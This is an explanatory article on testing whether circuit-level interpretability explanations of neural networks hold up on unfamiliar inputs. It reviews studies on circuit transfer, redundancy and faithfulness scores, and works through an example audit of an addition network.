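The familiar strings had at most 30 symbols, far fewer than the training strings, so an effect of length could have been mistaken for an effect of arrangement. Friedman and colleagues therefore split the new arrangements into strings of up to 32 symbols and longer ones. The simplified versions matched the original less well on both groups than on the familiar strings.

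The strongest directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even. At familiar depths, the original network and an eight-dimensional version made similar mistakes, often attending to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow. But at depths 11 and 12, the original was often right while the eight-dimensional version did poorly. The eight-dimensional version could therefore explain some of the original's errors but not its successes on deeper strings.

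Friedman and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. They chose the directions using training strings, so a sample with deeper strings might have produced a better simplification. A feature can also matter for generalisation while accounting for little of the variation between vectors, so a method that keeps the largest variation could drop it. The one-hot version instead made fewer errors than the original network, which spreads some attention over other brackets in deep strings. Removing that attention removed some of the errors.

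Another experiment applied the same test to larger networks trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, so a test that varied only depth would have missed the difference between languages. The worst case was a head that helps copy a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying it reduced agreement with the original network on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the new languages.

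The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Researchers have since run similar tests on circuits in pretrained language models.

### Circuits on other versions of the same task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, including addition. The variants changed the sentence structure, the number of items or the kind of item, but not the task. For each variant, the researchers found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They then scored each circuit on the test prompts of a related variant, and counted a failure if it did worse than that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

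Of the 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. One of the larger drops in faithfulness came from a task whose prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Some failures were smaller, since any shortfall beyond the noise counted as a failure.

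Among the addition variants, which the researchers tested only in Llama-3.1-8B, three transfers worked in both directions and two in only one. When Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by the connections that mattered for each, a circuit from sums of three numbers also covered sums of two, but the circuit from sums of two did not cover sums of three. An explanation of how a model computes a + b therefore needs a separate test before anyone applies it to a + b + c.

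A faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. In one experiment, researchers searched for a single circuit using a dataset that was half addition and half questions about boxes. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits found on either task alone were almost useless on the other, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. Of the connections in the combined circuit, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit, and 28% from both. High faithfulness on a wide mixture of inputs is therefore not evidence that the network handles them all with one procedure.

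Rephrasing a prompt can also change which connections matter. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

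The researchers hoped that weight-sparse transformers, like the one with the bracket-counting circuit, would use one circuit for all templates. Sparser models did have more overlap between templates. But for one of the two tasks they tried, the overlap between unrelated tasks rose about as much, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of rare and common words, seems to suggest the opposite. It used a copying task in which the model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C, and has to continue with D. The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, then extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words from each band and from a mixture.

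The circuits had many different connections but mostly did the same job. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared about 37% of the connections found in either, nearly as much as the 39% shared by two circuits from the same band. When the researchers started with the connections common to all the bands and added those found in only one band, accuracy on the other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on that band. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

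In the largest model, circuits from rarer words transferred to common words with 92.1% accuracy, but circuits from common words transferred to rarer ones with only 71.7% accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the circuits from rarer words. They also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Their tests correctly detected the two mechanisms, so the tests could find a real difference.

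Several differences in method could explain why these studies disagree:

- **What the researchers varied.** A model could treat rare and common words alike and still use different parts for different positions or sentence templates.
- **What they compared.** Wu and colleagues measured which connections the circuits share, and low overlap can occur without any difference in function. Rai and colleagues ran each circuit on the other variant, which is stronger evidence of a difference.
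- **How they found the circuits.** Rai and colleagues ranked connections using estimates of their importance, while Bayat Makou and colleagues removed connections one by one and checked the effect. On the copying task, ranking recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of models above 160 million parameters, compared with 79–99% for removal. A circuit with missing parts could fail on a new variant for that reason alone.
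- **How they ran the circuits.** Some researchers keep every connection that leaves a selected component, and others keep only the selected connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the looser method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

The choice of what to vary probably matters most, but none of these studies varied both word frequency and sentence template with the same method. Someone testing an explanation should vary several features of the input separately and run each circuit on the new inputs instead of counting the connections the circuits share.

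### Smaller circuits that did better on unfamiliar pictures

The best recent evidence for compact explanations comes from Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026). In *Certified Circuits*, they looked for the parts of an image-recognition network that identify a given class, such as crocodiles. They repeated the search 1,000 times on random subsets of the example pictures, leaving out each picture with a probability of 60%. They kept a neuron only if they were confident that more than 95% of such searches would select it. With these settings, adding, removing or replacing any one picture provably leaves the decision about each such neuron unchanged.

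The table gives accuracy for the network ResNet-101 and its circuits. The percentages in brackets show how much of the network each circuit kept.

| Pictures | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the source of the example pictures | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| OOD-CV, with objects in unusual poses or settings | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fool many networks | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |

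The certified circuits were smaller and did much better on unfamiliar pictures. The neurons they left out often responded to things that appear near the object, such as the wrist beside a digital watch. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because ordinary circuits of any size never exceeded 83% on ImageNet. The method also helped by choosing neurons that did not depend on particular examples.

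Anani and colleagues measured whether a circuit gives the right answer, not whether it gives the same answer as the network. They tested each class's circuit only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network was right 7% of the time, so the circuits disagreed with the network on at least 87% of the pictures.

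The circuits show that the network contains parts that could recognise these objects, but they predict very poorly what the whole network does with the objects. The one-hot attention in the bracket networks had the same problem, but to a much smaller degree. Simplification looks good in this study and bad in much of Friedman and colleagues' work because their work measured agreement with the original network, while this study used a different score.

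### Different circuits with equal scores

A researcher who has found one small, accurate circuit has reason to look for others, because Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that there can be many. They used a task in which GPT-2 reads an unfinished sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" and has to favour Mary over John as the next word. After finding one circuit, they searched for another and penalised any connection that the first already used.

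The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both were right every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. In 20 searches with this penalty, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. The penalty was not the main reason for the small overlap, because when the searches differed only in their random starting points, just 20 connections out of 6,560 appeared in every circuit.

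A circuit has fewer rivals when it has to reproduce more of the model's output. In these searches, a circuit only had to give one name a higher probability than the other. With another search method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% when the circuits only had to get the answer right, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word in its vocabulary. Comparing full output probabilities is therefore a better test than comparing a single answer.

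Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one valid way of performing the task among many, while Bayat Makou and colleagues would describe such circuits as samples of one mechanism. When testing an explanation, it is more useful to ask whether the circuits behave alike on new inputs. The pruned versions of BERT were almost equally accurate on familiar sentence pairs but differed widely on unfamiliar ones. Running the circuits on new kinds of sentences would show which, if any, still behave like the full model.

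This kind of redundancy also makes interventions harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of three connections that was right 86.7% of the time by itself. Removing any one of the three from the full model left the model's accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who only removed them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

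### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Even the score that researchers use to choose between circuits can mislead them. To run a circuit by itself, they have to replace the signals from the rest of the network, usually with signals from another prompt, averages or zeros. The circuit then receives inputs it would not normally get. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these inputs affect which circuit researchers choose.

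Researchers compared pairs of equally large circuits from the same search method on four language tasks. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. Then they ran it on 100 other prompts and measured how often it gave the same answer as the model or, in one task, an acceptable answer. When signals outside the circuit were replaced with signals from other prompts, the circuit with the better score did worse on the second set in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. When they were replaced with zeros, the range was 37.6% to 44.1%.

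The preferred circuit usually did only slightly worse. When the replacements came from other prompts, the average gap was one or two percentage points, but with zeros it reached almost 12 points for one search method. Some reversals are unsurprising, because one circuit can match the probabilities better than another without doing better on top answers.

To find the cause, Geng and colleagues selected 100 reversals that appeared on both sets of prompts and restored some of the normal signals around the circuits. In 96 cases, the score then ranked the better circuit higher. Because they tried up to 50 combinations of signals for each pair of circuits, this result shows that unnatural inputs can produce a reversal, but not how often they are the main cause. Both sets of prompts came from the same tasks, so the study doesn't show how these scores behave on unfamiliar inputs.

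Faithfulness scores on single prompts can also make a circuit look far worse than it is, because the score is often the ratio of the circuit's effect to the network's. If changing a word shifts the network's preference by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio is 21 instead of the ideal 1, although the difference is only 0.2. Wu and colleagues traced most of the extreme scores in their experiments to tiny denominators like this. When a ratio is extreme, the tester should check the raw difference before rejecting the explanation.

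### Choosing where to intervene

An intervention needs a map that links each step of the explanation to some part of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task in which a network has to decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that either both pairs contain matching shapes or neither does.

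An obvious explanation is that the network checks whether the first two shapes match, checks whether the other two match, and compares the answers. To test this, a researcher can find the part of the network that seems to hold the first answer and copy its activation from one run into another. If the copied answer was "match" and the answer it replaced was "no match", the network's final answer should flip.

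In a trained network, researchers could not find these answers in separate groups of neurons. They found them after rotating the space of activations, so that each answer depended on a combination of neurons. But Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and others which implies that, if there is no limit on how complex the map from network to algorithm can be, a network that solves a task can be mapped onto any algorithm that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. Passing the intervention test with such a map would therefore be no evidence that the network runs that algorithm.

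The tester should therefore limit the kind of map in advance, for example to rotations, and freeze the map along with the explanation. A powerful search can also find a variable that exists only on the inputs used in the search, so the intervention has to work on new inputs with the same map. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others as evidence that this is worth the effort. In that work, variables that researchers had located inside a model helped predict whether the model would succeed on altered versions of a task.

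### An audit of an addition explanation

Suppose a network reads and writes numbers digit by digit, and researchers fit an explanation to 2,000 random sums of numbers below 1,000. The explanation is that the network adds each column from the right and carries to the next column whenever a total reaches 10. It matches the network on every sum, and the researchers say the network has learned to add.

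An auditor first asks the researchers who proposed the explanation to state the target domain. They choose sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999,999, written in digits with a plus sign. This leaves out sums of three numbers and sums written in words. The auditor then freezes the explanation and the list of neurons that are supposed to hold the carry into each column. Next, the auditor writes a short program that follows the explanation's steps.

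The first comparison varies only the length of the numbers. The auditor draws 300 random pairs from each of three ranges: up to 9,999, up to 99,999 and up to 999,999. The program and the network agree on all 900 sums.

The auditor fixed the explanation before drawing the sums, so the limit for a single explanation, ln(1/δ)/m, applies to each range. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the limit after m tests without a disagreement is about 3/m. If 300 tests in a range show no disagreement, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the explanation disagrees with the network on at most about 1% of the sums in that range. For all three limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each must be raised to about 4.1/m. Each limit applies only to sums drawn at random from its own range.

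The auditor next uses the explanation to look for hard sums. Each carry can depend on the one before it, so the longest chains of steps occur when a carry passes through several columns. A carry passes through a column when the digits in that column add up to 9. In 999 + 1, the carry from the last column passes through two such columns. The auditor writes 100 six-digit sums for each possible chain length.

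| Longest run of columns that a carry passes through | Possible with numbers below 1,000? | Sums on which the network matches the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 100 of 100 |
| 1 | Yes | 100 of 100 |
| 2 | Yes | 100 of 100 |
| 3 | No | 0 of 100 |
| 4 | No | 0 of 100 |
| 5 | No | 0 of 100 |

The network fails whenever a carry has to pass through three or more columns. For example, it outputs 0 for 9,999 + 1. Checking all one million pairs of numbers below 1,000 would not have revealed this failure, because a carry between three-digit numbers never passes through more than two columns.

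The random tests missed these failures because they are rare. Two random digits total 9 with probability 0.1 and reach 10 with probability 0.45, so a carry that starts in a given column and passes through the next three has probability 0.45 × 0.1³, or 0.00045. In six-digit numbers it can start in three places, which gives a failure rate of 0.135%. The 900 random tests had about a 44% chance of finding no failures. The 1% limit was correct, but it does not hold if all the sums come from the difficult group, because such sums are then about 740 times as common as in the random tests.

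An intervention shows what the network does instead. In 352 + 641 = 993, no column produces a carry, but the tens and hundreds columns each add up to 9. The auditor activates the neurons that are supposed to hold the carry into the tens. If the network passes carries from column to column, as the explanation says, the extra carry should travel through both columns and give 1,003. The network outputs 903. Only the tens digit changes, so the network must work out the carry into the hundreds separately.

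This suggests a rival explanation: "A carry enters a column if one starts within the three columns to its right and every column in between totals 9." It is slightly longer than the original, and the two give the same answer for every pair of numbers below 1,000. Only the rival predicts 0 for 9,999 + 1 and 903 for the intervention.

The auditor used the failures to write the rival explanation, so can't also use them to test it. The auditor stops revising it and tests it on 1,500 new random pairs of numbers up to 999,999, and on another 1,500 in which a carry passes through at least three columns. If the rival matches the network on every pair, the upper limit on how often the two disagree is about 0.2% in each group. The auditor would then have a good explanation of the network, but not a general method of addition.

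### What the auditor can say

The right wording depends on which tests the explanation has passed. The examples use the imagined addition network where possible.

| Result | Wording |
|---|---|
| The explanation matches the network on the covered inputs, and nobody has tested it on others | "It reproduces the network's answers on these 2,000 sums." |
| No disagreements in m random tests | "On sums drawn in this way, it disagrees with the network at most about 3/m of the time, with 95% confidence." |
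| No disagreements on longer inputs or at the predicted weak points | "We found no failures with up to six digits, even when a carry had to pass through five columns." |
| The network fails in an identifiable group of cases | "The network adds numbers of up to six digits correctly in our tests unless a carry passes through three or more columns." |
| The outputs match, but interventions give the wrong results | "It predicts the network's answers, but the network gets them in some other way." |
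| The outputs and the interventions both match | "On the inputs we tested, these parts of the network carry out these steps." |
| A rival explanation fits every result | "Two explanations fit our results. They differ on 9,999 + 1, which we have not tested." |
| The explanation or circuit gets more answers right than the network | "The network has parts that could do this task, but the whole network often gets it wrong." |
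| A proof or a complete check shows that the network is right on the whole target domain, and a proof or interventions support the steps | "The network runs a general algorithm for sums of two numbers up to 999,999." |
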